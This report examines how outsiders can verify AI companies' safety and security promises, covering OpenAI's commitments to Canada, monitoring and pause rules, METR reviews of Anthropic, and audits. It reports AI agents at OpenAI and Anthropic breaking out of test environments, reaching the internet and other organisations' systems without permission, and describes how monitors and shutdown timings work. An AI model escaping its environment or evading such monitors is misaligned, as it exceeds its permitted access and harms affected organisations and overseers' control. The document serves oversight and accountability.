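- Date: does an outsider know when to check, because there is a deadline or a triggering event, or because the company reports that the change is already in force?
- Person: does a named person or post answer for it?
- Result: can anybody outside the company see whether it happened?

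### OpenAI's letter to Canada

OpenAI's letter of 26 February 2026 to Canada's AI minister describes the clearest published change to how a company handles credible threats, although it concerns threats to the public, not to OpenAI's staff. The change probably matters for staff too, since OpenAI would presumably apply the same referral criteria if someone typed a threat against one of its executives into ChatGPT.

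O'Leary wrote it two days after Canadian ministers had questioned the company about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, whom it had banned but not reported. The letter contains these commitments:

- Police contact: OpenAI will set up direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement, as the ministers had asked, so that referrals arrive quickly.
- Referral criteria: OpenAI has already stopped requiring a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. It will keep revising the criteria with the Canadian government and experts, and will work on transparency about its reports to the police.
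- Returning users: OpenAI will get better at detecting people who open a new account after a ban, starting with the most dangerous.
- Automated flags: OpenAI will periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.
- Local help: ChatGPT will direct users in distress to services in their own country or region.

O'Leary called these commitments "immediate" but gave no dates. The police contact is the easiest to check, because a Canadian officer can confirm it exists. It also takes little to set up, which may be why the ministers got it within two days of asking.

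The looser criteria matter most, and OpenAI said it had already adopted them. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which was probably before the shooting. If the new criteria were in force by then, OpenAI would have referred the attacker under them, but apparently nobody applied them to accounts the company had already banned. OpenAI did not promise in the letter to recheck old bans whenever the criteria change. That promise would have been more useful than most of those it made, and OpenAI could have limited the work to accounts banned for violence.

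OpenAI's promise to get better at catching banned users who return is the weakest. It already had a system for this, and the attacker got past it with a second account. Outsiders can't check whether the system has improved without a measure of how well it works. OpenAI could regularly have testers open new accounts after a ban and publish the share that the system catches.

Sam Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge on 24 April, writing that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. Four days later the company published its statement on community safety, which did not mention the town, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* pointed out. The statement also did not make clear which of the February promises OpenAI had acted on. OpenAI's *Safety* news page also lists a "Community safety report" dated 30 October, which would be a natural place for figures on police referrals.

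### OpenAI's promises after the Hugging Face attack

The next group of promises followed intrusions by the companies' own models. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records and found that Claude models had also reached other organisations' systems during tests.

OpenAI's first big step was to keep an earlier promise. Its Preparedness Framework, in force since 2023, sets out how the company judges a model's danger and which safeguards each level requires. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the top level, "Critical", for the hacking abilities of Astra, an unreleased model. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The framework had already committed OpenAI to pause at that threshold, according to Fortune's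 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI has given slightly different accounts of what prompted the wider changes. It told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening them in response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's abilities. Both can be true, but the reason for the safeguards affects how long they should last. A company whose models are good at hacking needs safeguards for as long as it builds such models, but it may be tempted to relax those it adopted after an embarrassing incident once people have forgotten the incident.

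The most precise new measure is a time limit. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that monitors models during training and testing and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the software pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a good rule because the teams have to justify continuing rather than stopping.

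A thief with a fast connection might still be able to copy a model's weights in an hour, so the rule doesn't replace limits on outgoing data. But it would have helped in July. OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. It also estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Using that much computing power makes the commitment more believable, but it also gives the company a reason to cut back on monitoring later.

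In November OpenAI said it can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the instruction, so most of the hour remains unless the stop is automatic.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had noticed in late May that agents were communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. To address this, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It has not published those rules, so outsiders cannot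 tell whether a worried engineer can now reach someone able to stop a run. OpenAI also called fully automatic shutdown for severe problems its "end goal" but gave no date.

Some promises left OpenAI to decide when it had done enough. On 26 August the company wrote that its largest planned training run would stay on hold until it had more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the run two days later, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The decision may have been sound, but OpenAI had not said beforehand what evidence would be enough, so outsiders could not check whether it had met its own condition.

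It is also unclear who looks after the framework. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, again without a date. The version it plans to replace contained the pause rule that worked in August, so the first thing to check in the new version is whether it keeps that rule.

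### Warnings from staff and engineers moved to security

OpenAI could have made some of these changes earlier. Months before the incident, two employees emailed top executives, warning that the company was not properly monitoring or securing its newest models during testing. This was roughly the weakness that the agents later exploited. The executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which carried a *New York Times* report based on the messages.

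OpenAI has promised clearer escalation rules, which would help an engineer who sees something strange and doesn't know whom to tell. The two employees knew whom to tell, but the people they told decided against them, so the promise does not fully address their case. A rule for that situation would let someone who isn't responsible for the release date order a pause, or would require executives to send the board their written reasons for rejecting a warning.

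OpenAI seems to have changed its priorities since then. AsiaOne reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, has taken charge of an effort to secure the company's internal systems. It also reports, citing one unnamed person, that in August he moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. If accurate, that move is a bigger commitment than most that OpenAI has published, but the company did not promise it publicly and could reverse it without telling anyone.

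Anthropic made a similar move earlier. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, in an effort that began in April. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not give a total, so its figure is hard to compare with the one for OpenAI, which the source gave only as a share.

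Anthropic invested heavily in security, reducing the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and setting its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. By its own account, it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and that was where its incidents happened.

### Anthropic's promises after its own incidents

Anthropic's promises became more specific over the summer. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), it promised to expand its monitoring and to do "more rigorous assurance work" with vendors, though the second promise is vague. It also promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of one incident "within the next week", or by 6 August. This was the clearest deadline either company set that summer, and a copy of the transcript was public by September.

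A month later, Anthropic replaced the vague promise about vendors with a list. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to several practices:

- Block internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from the test environment first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task can be solved, because a model stuck on an impossible task tends to look for another way.
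- Tell the model which systems are off limits, as an instruction and not as a description of the environment.
- Monitor the test continuously, and end it if the model goes outside its scope.

A tester can follow this list and an auditor can check it. Anthropic wrote that it had resumed external hacking evaluations with these practices in place and was also following them internally. It has also built software that blocks a model's attempt to escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The software is faster than OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the actions it recognises, but Anthropic gave no time limit for the person alerted.

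In September Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents. The first term is eight weeks, and Anthropic and METR can extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, and Anthropic will allow them to share confidential information. Anthropic also promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. By then Anthropic had found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

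Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic on 10 August and called the reply he received on the 24th "insufficient". In his second letter, Casar (2026) listed questions that he thought the company had not fully answered, including when its staff must escalate an incident to leadership and report it to the government and the affected organisations. He also asked whether Anthropic would publish a report as detailed as OpenAI's, and by what date.

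The question about escalation is reasonable, because Anthropic has described the software that raises an alert much more fully than the decisions people make afterwards. It could publish who must be told of an incident, and within how many hours, without helping an attacker. But Casar asked for too much when he asked whether Anthropic would commit to guardrails that guarantee no recurrence. No security team can honestly promise that, and a company that did would make its other promises less believable.

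### Standing pledges

Some security pledges predate all of these incidents. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, voluntarily committed at the White House to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased model weights. They promised to restrict the weights to people whose jobs required access, run a programme to detect insider threats, and encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

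OpenAI's 2023 promise about model weights covers less than it seems to. Neither the broad access to code that former employees complained about nor the recorder in the company's meeting room would have broken that promise.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, this time including xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They repeated the pledge on cybersecurity and insider threats, without a deadline. They also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Journalists could check which companies had published a framework by the day that summit opened, but no one had a similar way to check the security pledge.

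Companies now make their detailed security promises in safety frameworks. Anthropic describes two of its own in its Transparency Hub, a page on its voluntary commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which dates from December 2025, covers how it protects model weights and responds to safety incidents, and is meant to satisfy California's SB 53. Because that law is enforceable, a promise to protect weights is stronger in the Frontier Compliance Framework than in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Developers can still change their frameworks, but SB 53 requires them to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

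The Hub also contains one of the few standing pledges with a timetable. Anthropic promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which outside parties can review. Other pledges on the page are much looser, such as the requirement that vendors holding Anthropic's data or infrastructure accept extra security terms, including independent audits. Anthropic last updated the page on 23 July 2026, the day it stopped its hacking evaluations after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet from a partner's test environment. A general requirement for audits had not led anyone to check whether that environment was connected to the internet.

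Anthropic has also weakened its voluntary policy at least twice. Version 2.2, from May 2025, narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who already had access to the systems that process model weights. The White House commitments were supposed to address that kind of insider. Admitting that the controls can't stop such a person is better than falsely claiming that they can, but Anthropic lowered the standard shortly before it had to meet it.

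In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause development of a model that its own reviews classified as dangerous, citing competition and the lack of federal regulation, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026). The Hub describes the revision more gently, as reflecting Anthropic's "current understanding of AI". The pledge covered development, not security, but its removal bears on how reliable any voluntary promise is. Anthropic nevertheless paused some training for several weeks a few months later, after its incidents. OpenAI paused in August partly because its framework required it to. Anthropic's pause was voluntary, so it could decide against another one without breaking a promise.

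### The open letter on cyber defence

On 27 August 2026, the day after OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, an open letter signed by AI leaders called for a "global surge" in cyber defence. CBS News counted more than 100 signatories, and TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* later counted more than 150, including Hugging Face.

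OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks AI companies to provide "significant funding", training and hands-on support to under-resourced defenders such as hospitals and water utilities, make AI agents traceable, and share what they learn about monitoring. TechInformed reports that the letter sets no deadlines, binding requirements or investment amounts, and doesn't specify which signatories will provide the money and support. Some signatories linked the letter to products they already sell.

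The letter proposes sensible ways to measure progress, including how many organisations have protection, how quickly defenders contain attacks, and whether fixes work, but it gives nobody the job of collecting those figures. It would have been a set of commitments if each AI company had pledged a sum of money and a number of hospitals to help by the end of 2026, but a company could sign the letter as written and do nothing more.

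The comparison with OpenAI's letter to Canada is a little unfair, because more than 100 organisations rarely agree on anything precise. The letter is more specific, perhaps mainly because O'Leary had to satisfy a few ministers who had asked for particular things and could ask again.

### Scoring the promises

The table gives each promise one point for every question it answers.

| Promise | Action | Date | Person | Result | Score |
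|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February: police contact in Canada | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| OpenAI, February: looser referral criteria | Yes | Yes, already made | No | No | 2 |
| OpenAI, February: transparency about referrals | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| OpenAI, February: catching returning users | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| OpenAI, February: reviewing automated flags | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
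| OpenAI, February: local help for users | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| OpenAI, August: pause after a severe alert | Yes | Yes, 30 minutes | No | No | 2 |
| OpenAI, August: rules on who can stop a run | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| OpenAI, August: automatic shutdown | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| OpenAI, August: new Preparedness Framework | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Anthropic, July: transcript of an incident | Yes | Yes, one week | No | Yes | 3 |
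| Anthropic, August: practices for outside testers | Yes | Yes, in force | No | Yes, testers can confirm | 3 |
| Anthropic, September: METR investigation | Yes | Yes, eight weeks at first | No | Yes, METR can confirm | 3 |
| Anthropic, September: regular publication of findings | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| White House and Seoul: insider safeguards for weights | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| Seoul: publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes, February 2025 | No | Yes | 3 |
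| OpenAI's framework: pause at "Critical" | Yes | Yes, when a model reaches it | No | No | 2 |
| Anthropic's Hub: regular risk reports | Yes | Yes, every 3 to 6 months | No | Yes | 3 |
| Open letter on cyber defence | No | No | No | No | 0 |

No promise scores four, because none makes a named person or post responsible. O'Leary signed the letter to Canada but did not say who would carry out its commitments. Sottiaux's name became public through anonymous sources. Companies that receive threats have good reason not to name a security manager, who could become a target, but giving a job title would assign responsibility just as well.

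The score measures how easy a promise is to check, not how valuable it is. Three of the five promises that score three are promises to publish something. OpenAI's 30-minute rule could prevent a disaster but scores only two, because outsiders can't see whether staff follow it. It would score three if OpenAI published the number of severe alerts each quarter and the share that led to a pause within the limit. Anthropic scores higher partly because it promised documents and outside reviews, and its scores do not show that its systems are safer than OpenAI's.

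### Promises about threats to staff

None of the promises in the table concerns threats to a developer's own staff. After the recorder case, OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that "protecting our technology, data, and people is a responsibility we take seriously", which includes no specific action. Anthropic's statement that it tracks concerning behaviour through a person-of-interest process is more specific, but it describes a current practice and includes no promise to continue or improve it. The board's decision to protect the Amodeis covers two executives and their families, and the board can reverse it.

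Companies have some reason to say little about how they protect staff. A published list of home security measures would help an attacker, and a promise to protect every threatened employee could expose a company to lawsuits when it fails. Neither reason applies to a promise to warn employees quickly. A developer could announce that from 1 March 2027 its head of physical security will be responsible for telling any employee named in a credible threat within four hours and offering them a home security check within two working days. Each January it would publish how many employees it had warned and how many of them heard within four hours.

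That promise would score four. Keeping it would take little extra effort, since California already requires the company to log workplace threats, and it would give attackers no useful information. It would also cover people such as the Anthropic employees whose children someone allegedly threatened in April.

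## How outsiders can check that changes were made

If a developer promised to warn threatened employees within four hours and published its times each January, anyone could check whether it had kept its word. Few promises come with their own evidence, so outsiders usually have to look for it. They might be reporters, investors, union officials or employees who have nothing to do with security. A workable method has four steps:

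1. Turn the promise into a claim that could be false.
2. Work out what trace the claim would leave if it were true.
3. Find out who holds that trace and whether they have to share it.
4. Set a date to look again.

OpenAI has a rule that staff should pause a model's activity if they can't clear a severe alert within 30 minutes. A single counterexample would disprove the claim that staff have followed this rule for every severe alert since 1 September 2026, whereas no evidence could disprove a vague claim such as "OpenAI takes alerts seriously". If the specific claim is true, there will be a log of alerts with their times, a list of the people paged, and a record of when each run stopped.

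OpenAI holds all of these and has no general duty to publish them. An outsider can ask the company for quarterly figures, ask an evaluator with inside access to check, or wait for the logs to be disclosed in a lawsuit. The end of March 2027 would be a sensible date to look again, because two full quarters will have passed. Until then, it is unknown whether OpenAI has made the changes, and the lack of published evidence doesn't mean it has broken its commitment.

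Evidence that a company kept a promise is useful only if it would probably look different had the company broken it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company kept its promise. A company that kept it would say it had 99% of the time, and a company that broke it might still claim to have kept it 90% of the time, perhaps because its managers believe the claim. The company's statement then raises the chance that it kept the promise from 50% to only about 52% (99 ÷ 189). Now suppose an outside check would find no problems at 95% of companies that kept the promise and 20% of those that broke it. Finding no problems would, on its own, raise the chance from 50% to about 83% (95 ÷ 115).

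### Ranking the evidence

For most claims, the evidence ranks roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest:

1. The company's own statement that it made the change.
2. Documents the company wrote for another purpose, such as job advertisements, and saved copies of its old policies.
3. Statements and records that the law requires, such as securities filings and workplace logs.
4. Records that somebody else holds, such as police reports and court papers.
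5. An examination by an auditor or evaluator whom the company lets in.
6. A test that an outsider designs and runs without the company choosing the time or the questions.

Which source is the best evidence depends on the claim. A police report is better evidence than any audit to show when Anthropic called the police in August, but it contains nothing about how the company protects model weights.

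The San Francisco police reports are useful because Anthropic did not write them for publication. They showed the delay of almost four days in August. If Anthropic promised to report threats the same day, a reporter could request similar records for the first half of 2027 and compare the date of each message with the date of the call. California agencies normally have ten days to say whether they will release a record, though police can withhold much of an investigation file. The larger problem is that police have no record of threats the company never reported, so a run of same-day calls could mean either that Anthropic had become faster or that it had stopped reporting the threats it found late.

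Court papers sometimes confirm a change by accident. The FBI's account of the recorder at OpenAI shows that the executive conference room had no camera when someone hid the device but had one by 5 October. An agent who lies in a sworn statement risks prosecution, so this is good evidence that OpenAI fixed that weakness within about a week. But prosecutors include only what helps their case, and they had no reason to record whether OpenAI added cameras or locks to its other meeting rooms.

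Outsiders can learn more from civil lawsuits, because each side has to hand over relevant documents. British Columbia's suit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting could establish when OpenAI changed its referral criteria, unless the parties settle first or the court seals the documents.

Securities filings give reliable figures, but only on the narrow subject of what a company spends to protect its executives. Anthropic has disclosed what it spent on guarding the Amodeis in 2025, and its first yearly disclosures as a public company, probably in spring 2027, should include the figure for 2026. An increase would not show that anyone was safer. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had also confidentially filed to go public, according to CFO Dive. If it goes ahead, its public filing should let outsiders compare the two companies' spending.

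Outsiders can easily check a policy if someone saves a copy on the day a company makes a promise. Comparing two versions line by line shows what the company added or removed, as with the security standard that Anthropic narrowed in May 2025, but not whether anyone followed either version. METR (2026), the evaluator that Anthropic later engaged to investigate its incidents, used this method in May when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the public report, and promised another if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion. This is a good model for step four because METR described the expected change before the company made it.

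Job advertisements show what a company wants to build. Changes to an advertisement's wording are more useful than its disappearance, which could mean the company either filled the post or cancelled it. For example, if Anthropic dropped "and reputation" from the duties of its protective intelligence analysts, that would suggest it had narrowed the job, though a manager could still assign the old work.

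Employees can see records that the public can't, such as the incident log and hazard records that California's workplace law requires. An Anthropic engineer could use them to check whether the company recorded the April 2026 incident in which a man slipped into its lobby, and what it did about the door. These records are much better evidence than a statement that the company has "enhanced" security, but the log may not include threats that never reached the workplace.

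Whistleblowers can provide some of the missing information. The most valuable ones bring documents, such as the emails in which two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak security during testing. Without documents, an account is more credible if the person saw the events firsthand and if several people independently describe them the same way. Former employees can't confirm changes made after they left.

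Anthropic has described three internal channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system, a general forum and an anonymous channel for breaches of its scaling policy. The number of reports each year, and how many led to a change, would be better evidence that staff trust these channels than the fact that they exist.

### What an audit covers

In an attestation, an outside auditor signs a statement about a company's controls. Whether this is enough to confirm that the company made changes depends on the attestation's scope.

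In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over security and sometimes over related subjects such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were in place and suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate means an auditor found that, within a stated scope, the company had a proper system for identifying and treating its risks. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller checks in between.

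The company largely decides what the auditor looks at. A report on its paid service may leave out the computers that hold unreleased models. SOC 2 covers physical access only to places within the audited system, so it may include a data centre but exclude the lobby of a San Francisco office. The company can also exclude a supplier's controls, which matters because several of the attacks on AI companies came through suppliers. A reader should look for the system's boundaries, the dates, the excluded suppliers and the list of exceptions, where the auditor records the controls that failed.

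Auditors usually test samples. Suppose a company requires two people to approve access to model weights, but staff broke this rule in 2% of cases. An auditor who checks 25 approvals has about a 60% chance of finding no breach (0.98²⁵). With 150 approvals, the chance of missing the problem falls to about 5%. A clean report is therefore good evidence that staff don't routinely ignore a control, but weak evidence that they never do, and a thief may need only one exception.

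Anthropic makes its attestations available through its Trust Center website. It also holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. The certificate is evidence about how the company organises its AI work, but not about whether a stranger can still get into a building by following an employee.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Evaluators can go further than auditors by checking whether a company's reasoning is sound, as well as whether it followed its procedures. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they would pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the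 models were not yet capable enough, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers had read the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Some of those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about one of the company's main safeguards.

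Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on the internal report, so they checked Anthropic's argument but not the logs behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions after the company's feedback. The power to veto can still distort the record, because the public may never learn of a review that a company blocked.

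The terms improved that month. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that Anthropic had given six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic also gave up its veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The November reviewers could show readers less of what they saw than their colleagues in October, who had seen far less evidence but could publish everything they wrote. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important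 evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell where the gaps are, but they still can't check the reasoning.

In this case too, the private material was less reassuring. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private report put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. In both cases, the public version made the company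 look better than the private one did. Two examples can't establish a habit, but readers of other redacted reports should allow for that difference.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that this makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank can't remove its supervisor. The social ties are also a conflict of interest, which METR has disclosed. But METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is good evidence, but its reassurances deserve more caution.

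These reviews cover what AI models might do, but not how the company treats people who may pose a threat, such as a man with a rifle or an engineer who copies files. An evaluator with the same access could examine that too. It could draw 50 closed person-of-interest files at random, check when and why the company opened each one, and publish how many concerned people who had only protested.

### Casar's letter

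Legislators can ask questions that companies find hard to ignore, although a single member of Congress can't compel an answer. On 10 August 2026, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members in writing to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. On 2 September he told both companies that their answers fell short (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

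Casar (2026) called Anthropic's response "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs he asked for and had not fully answered most of his questions. He particularly wanted to know how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted environment, whether Anthropic had told anyone, and which internal systems such a model could reach. He also asked whether the company could now affirm that the three incidents it had found in 141,006 test runs were the only ones.

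Anthropic had assured Casar that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate that without the logs. His objection is fair, and it applies to many statements about security. The logs could show whether the claim is false, but only the company can see them. Anthropic could have let outsiders check the claim without publishing everything, either by releasing a redacted log or by having METR rerun the incidents with the safeguards switched on.

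Six days before Casar's deadline of 15 September, Anthropic publicly answered no to one of his questions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. The company's first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and staff found them in August while assembling material for METR. The January break-in had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months. Casar had already complained that the earliest incident he knew of, which he understood to date from April, went unnoticed for about three months.

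The company discovered the fourth incident because an outsider was about to read the files. Preparing evidence for an outsider makes a company count what it has, which can be as useful as anything the outsider finds.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but Anthropic was checking itself with its own model. An evaluator could read a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the software did not flag, but this could miss many incidents. Even if a sample of 3,000 contained none, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or about 472,000 transcripts. A better test would be to hide invented incidents among the real transcripts and count how many the search catches.

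A letter can also give outsiders a dated list of questions to follow up on. In April, Representative Josh Gottheimer asked Anthropic to explain leaks of its source code and changes to its safety policies, as Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reported. Outsiders could compare any explanation the company gave him with the next version of those policies.

### A study of the White House commitments

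Researchers have also tried to check many promises at once. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by July 2024. They used the original wording to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which meant 480 decisions across the 16 companies. They counted only material the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two researchers made each decision separately and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team discussed the other 117.

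The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which signed last, scored 13%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The three indicators were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats and limits on staff access to them. No company met all three. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two, while eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Only Anthropic's documents indicated that it had an insider-threat programme.

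The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The higher figure can't be right, because 11 companies scored zero and none scored above two points out of three. The other five could therefore have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8%. If Google and Amazon earned one point each and the other three earned two each, the average is 16.7%, which rounds to the summary's 17%.

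The study mostly measured what companies disclosed rather than what they did. A company could score zero despite guarding its weights well if it kept quiet about it, or get full marks for publishing a good policy that it ignored. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies had not promised to publish most of this information and may have had security reasons not to. They also gave credit for good steps even when a company did something contradictory elsewhere. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

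Public disclosure is better evidence of what companies have done for some commitments than for others. The companies had promised to encourage outsiders to report flaws, for instance by paying rewards. Outsiders can't respond to a reward they haven't heard of, so having no public scheme is nearly the same as having no scheme. The average score for that commitment was only 34%, and eight companies scored zero. This is stronger evidence of a broken promise than the lower score for weight security, because a careful company might well keep its security measures secret.

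High scores can also be misleading. The companies averaged 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, largely because many of them did not make models that generate either and so passed automatically.

The safest conclusion is that in 2024 the public could not confirm that most signatories were keeping their promise on weight security. To check what the companies did, someone would have to go inside them, count the accounts that could read the weights, and compare the number with the previous year's. As a simpler improvement, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, stating what they did about each one.

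### OpenAI's letter to Canada

By that standard, OpenAI would have had to report to Canada by 26 August 2026, six months after its letter about the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Its 28 April statement on community safety covered some of the same subjects. The table compares the promises O'Leary made in the letter with what OpenAI wrote in April.

| Promise in February | Evidence that would confirm it | Who holds it | Found in the April statement |
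|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact with Canadian police | The date it began, and how long referrals take to arrive | Canadian police, OpenAI | No mention |
| Referral criteria that no longer need a target, means and timing | Dated copies of the old and new criteria, and decisions made under each | OpenAI | Repeated as current practice |
| Work with Canada's government on the criteria | Dates of meetings, and changes that followed | The government, OpenAI | Input from experts; no mention of Canada |
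| Transparency about referrals | Regular counts of referrals, by country | OpenAI | No counts |
| Better detection of banned users who return | The share of test accounts that OpenAI catches | OpenAI, or testers it authorises | Steps to stop new accounts; no success rate |
| Regular review of the thresholds for automated flags | The date and result of each review | OpenAI | General statement that detection keeps improving |
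| Help that is local to the user | Test conversations from different parts of Canada | Anyone | Stated as current practice |

Everything in the last column comes from OpenAI itself, which makes it the weakest kind of evidence. It slightly supports the claims about looser criteria and local help. It doesn't show that OpenAI broke any of the other promises, since a company can set up a police contact without mentioning it in a blog post. The next document to compare with the letter is OpenAI's community safety report of 30 October.

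An outsider in Canada could confirm that OpenAI and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police agreed on a contact by requesting police records under Canada's Access to Information Act. Federal bodies normally have 30 days to respond. The requester could ask for the date of the agreement and the number of referrals since then. Neither would identify a suspect, but the police might still refuse to give the number.

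Anyone can test the promise of local help. A volunteer in Halifax could tell ChatGPT that she feels hopeless and note which helpline it offers, and a friend in Yellowknife could do the same. Each should try it with and without sharing a location, because O'Leary's example concerned users whose location OpenAI knows. They should keep violence out of their messages, because a reviewer might take them seriously. Good results would show that ChatGPT offers local help, but not that it had improved, unless somebody ran the same test before February. Outsiders often forget to record what a company was doing beforehand, and then can't tell whether it has changed anything or only described its existing practice.

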